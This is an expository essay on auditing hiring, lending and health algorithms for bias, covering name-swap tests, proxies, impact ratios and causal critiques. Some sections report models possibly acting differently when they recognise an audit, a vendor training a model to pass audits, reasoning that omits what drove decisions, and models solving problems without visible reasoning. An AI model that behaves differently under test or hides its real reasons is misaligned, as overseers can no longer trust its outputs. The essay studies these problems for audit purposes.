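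On yes-or-no hiring decisions, the interval ran from a gap of 0.5 percentage points in favour of white applicants to 0.2 in favour of Black applicants. The interval is narrow, but each racial group received only 600 of these decisions, so the estimated gap of 0.2 points amounts to about one decision. The names seem hardly ever to have changed an answer, perhaps because few of the twelve different job applications were borderline enough for a name to matter.

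### What the null result excludes

A small study can miss a real gap. To deal with this, Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a gap of a stated size. They took their limits, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings, from Lukk's results. The test rules out a gap of that size if the whole 90 per cent interval lies inside the limit.

Their first set of hiring rankings was too small to pass, so they collected 600 more bundles from each model. The combined estimate was 0.008 places in favour of Black applicants, with a standard error of 0.027:

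$$0.008 \pm 1.645\times 0.027 = -0.036 \text{ to } 0.052$$

This rules out a gap of 0.067 places in either direction. The hiring ratings also passed, but barely, because the data still allow an advantage of up to 0.084 points for Black applicants. The researchers decided to add the extra rankings after seeing the first result, so the ranking test is a little less convincing than one planned from the start.

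The study rules out the reversal only for Black applicants, and only on average across five models. The penalty that Lukk found fell on Asian claimants. The study does not rule out the reversal in rankings of borrowers or patients, where it could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively. The models could also declare ties, so a system that forces them to rank near-equal candidates might still produce the reversal.

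Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's own appeals on their five models. Both effects went in the direction Lukk had reported, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The charity appeals may contain something that brings out the effect, or the original effect may have been partly due to chance.

The researchers planted disparities of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 in their triage rankings, and their analysis reliably detected only the largest, which points to a similar limit. Planting a disparity in the results tests the statistics, not the model's behaviour. To test both, an auditor could instruct a copy of the model to mark one group down and run the whole audit on it.

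An audit should also check that the model responds to things that ought to matter. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100 but still shortlisted every version. If removing three required qualifications doesn't change a yes-or-no answer, then getting the same answer after changing the name is only weak evidence that the model doesn't discriminate.

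### Where the applicant appears in the list

The largest effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured in the disguised rankings came from the order in which applicants were listed. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. That advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The margin of error is too wide to say that list position mattered more than race or sex, but its effect was at least comparable.

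Other models have shown much stronger position effects, and in both directions. In Roy and colleagues' study, all four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the weaker résumé more than half the time when the stronger one came first. An auditor who always lists the white applicant first could find a racial gap in either direction, depending on the model. Showing each pair in both orders removes this effect from the audit, but real applicants still face it if the employer's software lists them in only one order.

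The rule on ties can matter even more. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open models compare résumés in pairs. When the models had to pick one, they overwhelmingly chose whichever came first, and one comparison with Anglo applicants gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, equivalent to choosing 39 minority applicants for every 100 Anglo applicants. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94 per cent of pairs as ties, and the disparity disappeared.

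Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, which is fair if the employer's system allows ties. But an employer who makes a model choose between near-equal candidates would be using the forced answers, and any disparity in them would affect real people.

### Do models hide a preference when they spot a test?

To measure how often the models recognized a test, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. They asked this once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open question. The table gives the share of requests that the models described as a test of fairness or bias.

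| What the request contained | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| One application under names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| One application repeated, with only a hobby or neighbourhood changed | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

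The multiple-choice question evidently suggested the answer, since models labelled 74 per cent of the placebo bundles as fairness tests even though these contained no racial contrast. Responses to the open question are more credible, and in these the models nearly always identify a transparent bundle as a test but almost never identify a disguised bundle or a single application as one. But the models give these responses after the decision, so they can't show that a model detected the test while deciding, or that detecting it changed the decision.

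Equal treatment in transparent tests seemed to be the best evidence for such a change. Lukk argues that equal splitting is specific to race and sex, because models split the money equally in only 3 per cent of transparent bundles where the appeals differed in the cause of need. But a donor might reasonably care whether someone lost a job through a layoff or through drinking. A better comparison would vary a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a hobby or neighbourhood. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the models declared a tie in every bundle that differed only by one of those details, just as they did in every bundle that differed only by race.

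So the ties aren't evidence of a hidden racial preference. Models may give equal applications equal ranks, as the instructions allowed. They might also tie because they recognise a test, since they described the hobby bundles as fairness tests just as often. Either way, a tie doesn't show how a model would treat one of these applicants alone, so a transparent ranking is a poor test of a system that scores people one by one.

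Studies with more realistic instructions also fail to show a suppressed prejudice against minorities. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to a simple test, the gaps that appeared favoured Black applicants, even after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from a company's description. If the models had suppressed a prejudice in the simple version, one might expect the details to bring out a preference for white applicants. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent.

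Reasoning had a similar effect in a small follow-up by Vohra and Ravikiran. With reasoning switched on, the rating advantage that two models gave Black job applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, while the models recognized the test about as often as before. Changing the instructions or settings can evidently alter a gap without making the test more or less obvious.

Even a strong hint that a model is being tested for bias does not always make a gap disappear. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese corporate setting and found that they favoured women. Telling the models to disregard gender did not reduce the effect in any of them, but removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of it.

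### Building a better test

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that a defensible audit needs several formats, a planted control, and a check that every group received the same applications. For a particular employer, the most important format is the one it uses. If its system scores applicants one at a time, the auditor should submit each version of an application as a separate request, using the employer's instructions. If the system ranks applicants, the auditor should rotate their positions, disguise the comparison, and run a placebo test.

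A model tested one application at a time is probably less likely than a recruiter to detect the test. The recruiter may remember a similar résumé from last week, or grow suspicious when an applicant never returns a call. The model receives only the text, and a real application with the name changed looks like ordinary work. The auditor can also run obvious and disguised versions of the same comparison to see whether the presentation affects the answer, which would be very hard to do with staff.

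But if a model does recognise a test format and changes its behaviour, it damages the audit more than a few suspicious recruiters would. If three recruiters out of twenty become suspicious, the other seventeen still reveal how the firm treats applicants, whereas every answer from a single model may be wrong in the same way, and sending more applications won't help. A vendor could even train a model to behave well under audit, and Vohra and Ravikiran warn against using their recognition question for that purpose.

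An auditor with a good log can catch this by replaying a few hundred past applications under the same conditions as the rest of the audit and comparing the new scores with the original ones. If the scores differ by more than the system's normal variation between runs, either the system has changed or it behaves differently in the audit than in real work.

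## Discrimination that a matched test does not show

Even a flawless name-swap test detects only discrimination that depends on the name. A system that never receives a name, or any other statement of race or sex, will always pass. It can still disadvantage a group if its designers chose a misleading outcome for it to predict, or if other facts in the file reflect race or sex.

### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

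Many US health systems use commercial software to help choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm calculated a risk score for each patient from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

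A matched test on race would have found no discrimination, because race was not an input. An auditor who changed a patient's recorded race from Black to white would have got the same score.

The researchers instead compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. To estimate how many places Black patients lost as a result, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

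The algorithm was flawed because its makers had it predict the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' own biases. Whatever the reasons, even an accurate prediction of cost would understate how sick Black patients were.

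The algorithm also predicted costs accurately. Among patients with the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have approved the algorithm too.

To confirm the cause, the researchers trained three new algorithms, again without race, that differed only in the outcome they predicted. When the algorithm predicted total costs, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group. Their share was 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Predicting a combination of health and cost removed 84 per cent of it.

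In Kleinberg and colleagues' formula, this is the part of a gap that comes from the choice of outcome. Obermeyer's team could measure it because a hospital has health records for patients it does not select, while an employer has no performance records for applicants it rejects. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring algorithms often predict past employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. An auditor would usually have no independent measure of performance to compare with those decisions or ratings.

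When a better measure exists, finding the problem may not require a whole hospital's data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method, AEquity, that identified the least biased of the same three outcomes using a sample of 1,024 patients.

### The same error among thousands of doctors

Suppose doctors, rather than an algorithm, had each chosen patients for the programme. About 1.3 per cent of the patients in the study enrolled in a given year, and 19 per cent of those were Black. At those rates, a doctor with 1,000 patients would choose about 13 a year, two or three of them Black. Comparing the health of so few people could not show that the doctor was biased.

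An investigator could pool the choices of thousands of doctors, and might well find that the Black patients they chose were sicker than the white ones. The cause would be much harder to find. Some doctors might consider past costs, while others might favour patients who kept their appointments or asked for help. Doctors also don't give every patient a score, so the investigator could not compare patients whom a doctor considered equally needy. Nobody could retrain the doctors on three outcomes to see which one caused the gap. This contrast underlies Mullainathan's argument that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people.

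The doctors in the study had a chance to correct the algorithm's error, since they decided whether to enrol many of the patients it referred to them. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of score would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent. The doctors therefore corrected little of the error, though administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

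### What a résumé reveals without a name

Removing race from the inputs does not remove its proxies. A proxy is a fact that correlates with a protected trait closely enough to stand in for it, such as a postcode in a segregated city. Researchers call it demographic leakage when someone can still work out a person's race or sex from a file after the obvious identifiers have been removed.

Leakage matters for matched tests because many employers now remove names before screening. If the model never receives a name, swapping names can't change its answer, however it responds to the rest of the application.

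In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without names and made 40 versions of each, changing only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque, another Mandarin and a robotics club. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored at least 0.92 at identifying the intended ethnicity and 0.91 at identifying sex. They also tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical.

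The researchers chose these details from common stereotypes, which probably made the applicants easier to identify than real ones. Languages gave the strongest clue to ethnicity. When the researchers removed the other details first, one model's accuracy hardly changed, and it collapsed only when they removed the languages too. That left no clues at all, so this test could not show whether hobbies and volunteering alone would have revealed ethnicity.

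Chen and Xiao filled that gap by listing professional-level English in the languages line for every applicant. The nine models they tested still named the intended background 76 per cent of the time. The models were always right when the clues were explicit, but their success with faint clues ranged from 9 to 69 per cent across models.

But a model that can identify an applicant's background may not use it, so leakage is a reason to test a system's decisions but is not itself evidence of discrimination. When Chen and Xiao asked for a suitability score, the scores of minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models shortlisted every applicant, so their shortlists could not have shown a gap.

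AI can also introduce leakage before an application reaches the employer. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from 30 real, anonymous job-seeker profiles. They combined each profile with 40 names, so that only the name varied. They then deleted the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form, changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*, for example. Small differences in the choice of neutral words still allowed a simple statistical program to reliably identify the résumés written for women. Whether the name was Turkish or German left much weaker traces.

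Counterfactual probing can therefore miss some discrimination. Suppose a woman has a chatbot write her résumé, and an auditor later replaces her name with a man's. The résumé still has the wording the chatbot produced for a woman. If the employer's model scores that wording lower, it lowers the score of both versions, and the auditor finds no gap. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether screening models penalize such wording. To find out, an auditor would have to generate the résumé again under each name.

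### Differences that disappear in an average

Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as the effects of sex did across the employers that Kline and colleagues studied. A single model's effects can also cancel out across applicants.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked for such effects in 982,656 summaries of fictitious résumés. Four fairly small models summarized each résumé under eight names that suggested different combinations of race and sex. Each summary had three sentences describing the applicant's experience and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for the job. On average, the name made almost no difference to the length or tone of a summary.

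In a small share of cases, however, the wording of the assessment changed a lot. Llama credited an applicant for a chief executive's job with "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's. When the name was a Black man's, it listed the same applicant's strengths as "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", which sounds more like a record of having done the job.

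To test whether such changes mattered, the researchers had two models score applicants out of ten. When Gemma scored the original résumés, the eight versions differed by at least two points in 8 per cent of cases. When it scored only the assessment sentence, the figure rose to 21 per cent. No group consistently gained or lost from the assessment sentences, so an audit of group averages would have found little wrong. With the full four-sentence summaries, the figure was again 8 per cent, so the risk arises mainly where a recruiter or another model relies on the assessment alone.

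Much of this variation may have little to do with names. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where a new name produced an unusually large change in wording, a new random seed alone also produced one. As with other borderline applications, only repeated runs under each name can show whether the name made a difference.

Nghiem and colleagues suggest an inexpensive first step: running each application twice without changing anything. This reveals most of the unstable cases, so an employer could send them to a person for review without knowing any applicant's race.

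### Record audits and the four-fifths rule

A record audit uses real outcomes, so it can detect the effects of proxies and badly chosen targets. In US employment, the usual test is the four-fifths rule. The auditor divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. If the ratio is below 0.8 and chance is an unlikely explanation, the practice has what regulators call an adverse impact. The federal government has abandoned the legal theory behind the rule, but the ratio is still useful.

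Suppose one tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool discriminates against white applicants for the warehouse job and against Black applicants for the finance job, but an auditor who combines the results for both jobs will find no racial gap.

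To check the finance result for chance, the auditor divides the difference in rates by its standard error. With $s_w$ and $s_b$ for the two selection rates, $n_w$ and $n_b$ for the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ for the overall rate of 50 per cent,

$$z=\frac{s_w-s_b}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_w}+\frac{1}{n_b}\right)}}=\frac{0.60-0.40}{\sqrt{0.25\times 0.02}}\approx 2.8$$

A $z$ above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. If only 20 people from each group had applied, the same rates would give a $z$ of about 1.3, and the auditor could not rule out luck.

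The rule can miss discrimination that a matched test would catch. An employer that contacted 25.1 per cent of white applicants and 23.0 per cent of Black applicants, the averages in Kline and colleagues' experiment, would have an impact ratio of 0.92 and pass easily. The rule can also flag an employer that treats everyone alike, so a low ratio is only a reason to investigate.

### A hiring tool that passes only when the jobs are pooled

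The warehouse and finance example comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), which gives no numbers for it. The article summarises *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), in which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied real decisions. They obtained about 4.2 million applications made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the hiring-software company pymetrics.

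Applicants to employers that use pymetrics play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to identify people who play like a sample of at least 50 current employees in the role. Employers rarely consider applicants the model does not recommend. An auditor has no name to swap in such a system, and can't find out how the same person would have played the games as a member of another race.

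The tool passed when the researchers pooled all the applications. It recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled figures.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, since US guidelines apply the rule job by job. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6 per cent) had an adverse impact on them. These positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions had an adverse impact, and these received 15 per cent of their applications. If the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group in those positions, about 41,000 more of their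 applications would have gone forward.

Grouping the positions by type of work still hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, but one position in six had an adverse impact. In sales, the overall ratio was 0.94, and only 2 of 64 positions had one.

Chance is unlikely to explain many of these results, because the researchers limited the expected share of false alarms to 5 per cent, or about four of the 82 positions. The study may have missed some disparities, because only about 40 per cent of applicants gave their race and it left out positions with too few who did. It also had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so it can't show which disparities an employer could justify.

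pymetrics tries to remove disparities from each model before clients use it, which makes the result more striking. It also means that the way an auditor groups the data can decide the outcome. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

They also found a harm that an audit of one employer would not reveal. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none, more than if the decisions had been independent. They found no such excess in Kline and colleagues' data on 108 large employers. Applicants whom one employer turns down may therefore have a better chance with another that doesn't use the same vendor.

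### Can anyone switch a person's race?

A more basic objection to matched tests would apply even if auditors could swap every detail in a file. In a 2019 law review article, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that these tests mistakenly treat race like a drug in a medical trial, which researchers can give to one of two otherwise identical people. In her view, race is a social category made up of how a society regards and treats people, where they tend to live and study, and what others take their choices to mean. An auditor who holds all of that fixed has little left to vary.

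The philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made a similar argument about sex in a 2020 paper on machine learning. Computer scientists often draw sex as a separate cause, with arrows leading to its effects, such as a choice of career. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some of these supposed effects are part of what makes sex the social category it is, so a researcher can't change the category without changing those parts too.

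An auditor who changes a Malay applicant's ethnicity to Chinese in the Singapore experiment must decide whether to keep the line about volunteering at a mosque. If the line stays, the test will miss any penalty for it. If the auditor replaces it, an employer may object that the two applicants now differ in experience as well as ethnicity. More data will not settle which comparison is right, because the disagreement is about what counts as part of a person's ethnicity and what an employer may fairly consider.

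Some computer scientists try to avoid the problem by changing both the trait and its consequences. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus take this approach in a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They call an algorithm fair if a person would have got the same result had the trait been different from the start. The health algorithm passes a test that changes only race but probably fails this one, since a white patient with the same illnesses would have tended to cost more and so to get a higher score.

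The approach needs a diagram of what causes what, and Kusner and Loftus acknowledge that many diagrams can fit the same data. Researchers have to choose among them using experiments and expert knowledge. The approach also does not resolve Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to drawing race or sex as a separate cause at all.

#### What a name swap does measure

A defender of matched tests can concede most of this. The auditor need only claim that changing a name changes a signal of race, rather than anyone's race, and that the test measures how the decision-maker responds to that signal. Nghiem and colleagues take this view of their own work and treat the labels for race and sex as shorthand for what a name suggests.

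Changing only the name on an application may be enough to test for disparate treatment, since an employer can respond only to what it perceives or infers about an applicant. If a model reliably accepts the same application under many white names and rejects it under many Black ones, the applicant doesn't need a theory of what race is to show that something is wrong.

The defence is much stronger for a test that finds a gap than for one that doesn't. Kusner and Loftus note that equal treatment under two names rules out names as a source of bias, but that few other aspects of ethnicity are as easy to test. A vendor that reports its model ignores names has not shown whether the model is biased through languages, neighbourhoods, career breaks or the outcome it predicts.

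#### The objection applies to tests of people too

Kohler-Hausmann's criticism applies to correspondence studies of employers as much as to tests of software, and it applies even more strongly to paired testing. If employers discriminate partly by reacting to how people speak and dress, then matching testers on dialect and dress removed some of what the researchers wanted to measure.

The objection is therefore no reason to prefer a pool of twenty recruiters to a model. If anything, the difficulty is easier to manage with a model, because an auditor can change the name, the languages and the volunteering separately, then all together, and publish every result. People who disagree about what ethnicity includes can then each look at the comparison they think is right. With human employers, each extra comparison would take thousands more applications.

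## Whether it matters that nobody can read the model's reasons

Every test so far treats the model as a sealed box. An auditor changes what goes in and records what comes out, without learning how the model gets from one to the other. Critics call such models opaque, but the word runs together three questions:

- Can anyone predict what the model will do with an application?
- Can anyone explain why it did it?
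- Can the applicant obtain the evidence?

Whether someone can obtain a model is a separate question from whether anyone can understand it. An employer can keep a simple scoring formula secret, and a developer can publish a model that nobody understands. Access to the evidence depends more on companies and courts than on the model, so this section assumes for now that a rejected applicant has the model and all the records.

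### What running the model can settle

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that nobody needs to read a model, because anyone with access can run it. That works for predicting a single decision, but it is much harder for a regulator to learn how the model will treat every future applicant. If applications differed in only twenty yes-or-no details, there would be more than a million possible versions, and the model might treat applicants unfairly because of a combination that nobody tested. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated part of the search by having one language model read sample applications and suggest details that might sway a decision. They then added and removed each detail in hundreds or thousands of applications. Besides preferences based on sex and race, they found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, though the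 job description didn't mention languages. Two others favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Changing only the applicants' names would have missed both preferences, but the automated search also misses any detail that the first model doesn't suggest.

Explaining the model's decisions is harder. Suppose the employer's system never receives names, and it rejects the applicant, who took two years off to raise a child. An auditor replaces the gap with two years of work, and the model accepts her. This shows that the break led to the rejection, but not why the model counts a career break against anyone. It may have learned to do so from sales records in which people with breaks sold less, or from the ratings of managers who disliked working with mothers. Two models trained on these different records could give identical answers to every application, so an auditor could not distinguish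 them by testing from outside.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) makes this kind of experiment routine for individual decisions. For each candidate, the method takes the details that may be proxies for a protected trait, changes them to the values of an advantaged group, and scores the application again. It then reports how far the score moved and which details were responsible. That would help a plaintiff a great deal, but someone still has to decide whether each detail, such as a career break, is a proxy or a qualification.

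### How well people explain themselves

The applicant could at least ask a recruiter for an explanation. The classic case against trusting the answer is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argues that people explaining their own behaviour often don't remember what influenced them. Instead, they pick whichever cause seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

Nisbett and Wilson review an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Writers who believed they had chosen freely moved towards the view in the essay. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and reported no change. Nisbett and Wilson also wrote to the researchers behind a series of similar experiments to ask whether what people said about their motives matched how they had behaved. Only three still had the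 data to check, and all three found correlations close to zero.

Nisbett (2006), in a short essay also titled *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked readers whether they knew why they had hired their most recent employee over the runner-up. The 1977 theory implies that they sometimes would, because people explain themselves accurately when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. A recruiter who rejects a driver for having no licence, for example, will probably give the right reason. A name that slightly lowers a recruiter's opinion of a whole file is much harder to notice, and a recruiter who does notice has good reason to deny it.

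Critics replied that the theory never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't observe, and that some of the supporting studies used the wrong statistics. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. But even the weaker claim that a recruiter can be sincere and still be wrong about their own reasons is a problem for a court.

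Lawyers have always looked beyond what decision-makers believe about their own reasons. In cross-examination, they can compare a person's testimony with written records and past decisions. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, a 1989 US Supreme Court case about an accounting firm's refusal to make a woman a partner, the evidence included partners' written comments, one of which recommended "a course at charm school". Cross-examination may also show that a manager who says he rejected a woman for lack of experience hired a man with less, or gave a different reason in an email at the time. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing*, an age discrimination case from 2000, the same court held that a jury may infer discrimination partly from the fact that the employer's explanation was false.

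### How well models explain themselves

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may be no more useful to an auditor than a recruiter's memory, because a model can write a sensible justification that leaves out what changed its decision.

Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and another model to look for mentions of race or sex in the reasoning of models that favoured Black and female candidates. They found none. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length, and it selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or sex, but its written reasoning never acknowledged either.

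Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, using pairs of applications that differed only in the attribute being tested. They counted an influence as unmentioned if the model's reasoning cited it as a justification in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. In hiring, they found unmentioned preferences for women in five models and for applicants with Black-sounding names in five, mostly of 3 to 5 points. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than applicants from the majority religion, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed.

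That 12 per cent looks worse than it is. The size of the effect and its statistical significance imply that the decision changed in about 350 of the 2,500 pairs, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 in favour of the majority one. If the 130 were due to chance, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, which leaves about 90 changes caused by religion. A model that cited religion every time it affected the decision would therefore have cited it in only about a quarter of those 350 pairs, and the researchers would still have classed the influence as unmentioned. On these assumptions, Claude's reasoning may have cited religion in up to half of the cases where it mattered.

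Chance can't explain why the models' reasoning in Karvonen and Marks's test left out race and sex. Even if race or sex caused only a quarter of the 63 changes, candid reasoning would have mentioned race or sex about 16 times.

Open discussion of a trait also doesn't show that the trait had no effect. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and sex far more often than the other models, and in loan decisions it described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". It still approved women about 2 percentage points more often than men, usually without citing sex as a reason.

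#### What a false explanation proves

In one pair of loan applications that differed only in religion, Claude Sonnet 4 called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one version but said creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. A lawyer who caught a loan officer doing this would have excellent evidence of discrimination. With a model, the lawyer can test for such contradictions on demand, but someone would also need to rerun the unchanged application to see how much the reasoning varies when religion stays the same.

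But the inference from *Reeves* doesn't apply well to models. When a manager lies about a rejection, a jury may reasonably suspect that he is hiding something. A model can produce a false justification without anyone trying to hide anything, because training rewards text that sounds right. A false explanation from a model is therefore a reason to ignore the explanation, and the applicant still has to prove discrimination from the decisions.

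Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer record of how models reach their answers. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For models the institute had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the announcement, that some properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) link the ability to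 solve problems without visible reasoning to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, and expect the problem to grow.

The institute tested models on maths rather than hiring, but models have never needed to write out their reasoning to screen a résumé. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on problems a model can't solve without it. If they are right, the range of problems on which written reasoning is more faithful is shrinking.

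#### When the law demands an explanation

US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Title VII gives rejected job applicants no such right. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a lender's stated reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision, and that researchers' tests for this can contradict one another.

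Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant whose income is too low and whose debts are too high. Either would have been enough for a rejection, but the notice mentions only income. One common test of this explanation keeps only the information it mentions. The model still rejects the applicant, so the explanation passes. Another test removes only that information. The model rejects the applicant again, because of the debts, so the explanation fails. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes how the applicant can fix the problem in the notice and still get another rejection.

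A lender or employer might also use a language model to turn another model's output into a readable letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this by giving language models a list of the facts that had counted for and against a person. The letters almost always stated the predicted probability correctly. Of the errors about whether a fact helped or hurt the person, 86 per cent presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. If nothing in the file seemed to justify the outcome, the language model invented a reason.

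### How people built the model

An auditor can tell the two career-break models apart by looking at their training data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that learned from ten years of hiring data in which most of the successful applicants were men. The tool marked down graduates of all-women's colleges and any résumé containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

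The paper argues that software for explaining the tool's decisions would have attributed them to neutral facts, such as technical skills, and concealed the bias. That seems too pessimistic, since a list of the words that lowered a score might well have included "women's". But the training data could have shown why the word lowered scores, which such a list could not.

The outcome a model learns to predict, called its objective, can be equally revealing, as it was for the health algorithm. If a hiring model predicts managers' ratings, an investigator can ask why the firm chose ratings over sales, whereas twenty recruiters asked the same question are unlikely to give a single answer.

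Employers who rent a general-purpose language model have no such objective to inspect, but researchers can compare the model at different stages of its training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) did this and found that alignment, a form of post-training, strengthened a model's preferences for women and Black candidates and its penalty for disabled ones. This finding supports the explanation Gao and his co-authors could only suggest for the reversal of the racial gap. It also identifies a decision by the developer that a lawyer could ask about.

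### Knowing a trait and using it

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict an applicant's sex or race from these numbers, even when the résumé doesn't state it.

Belinkov explains in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that a successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model's predictions depend on it. Similarly, a recruiter can notice that an applicant is a woman without discriminating against her.

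To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing a property from the activations and measuring the effect on the output. Karvonen and Marks applied a similar idea to hiring. They averaged a model's activations for white applicants and for Black applicants, and took the difference as the direction in which the model represents race. If $v$ is the list of activations for one applicant, $u$ is that direction with its length set to 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups, the edited activations are

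$$v' = v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

The product $v\cdot u$ measures how far the activations lean towards one group. Suppose it averages 3 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. The edit sets it to the midpoint, 2, for everyone and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. If the racial gap in decisions then disappears, the model was probably using the racial information.

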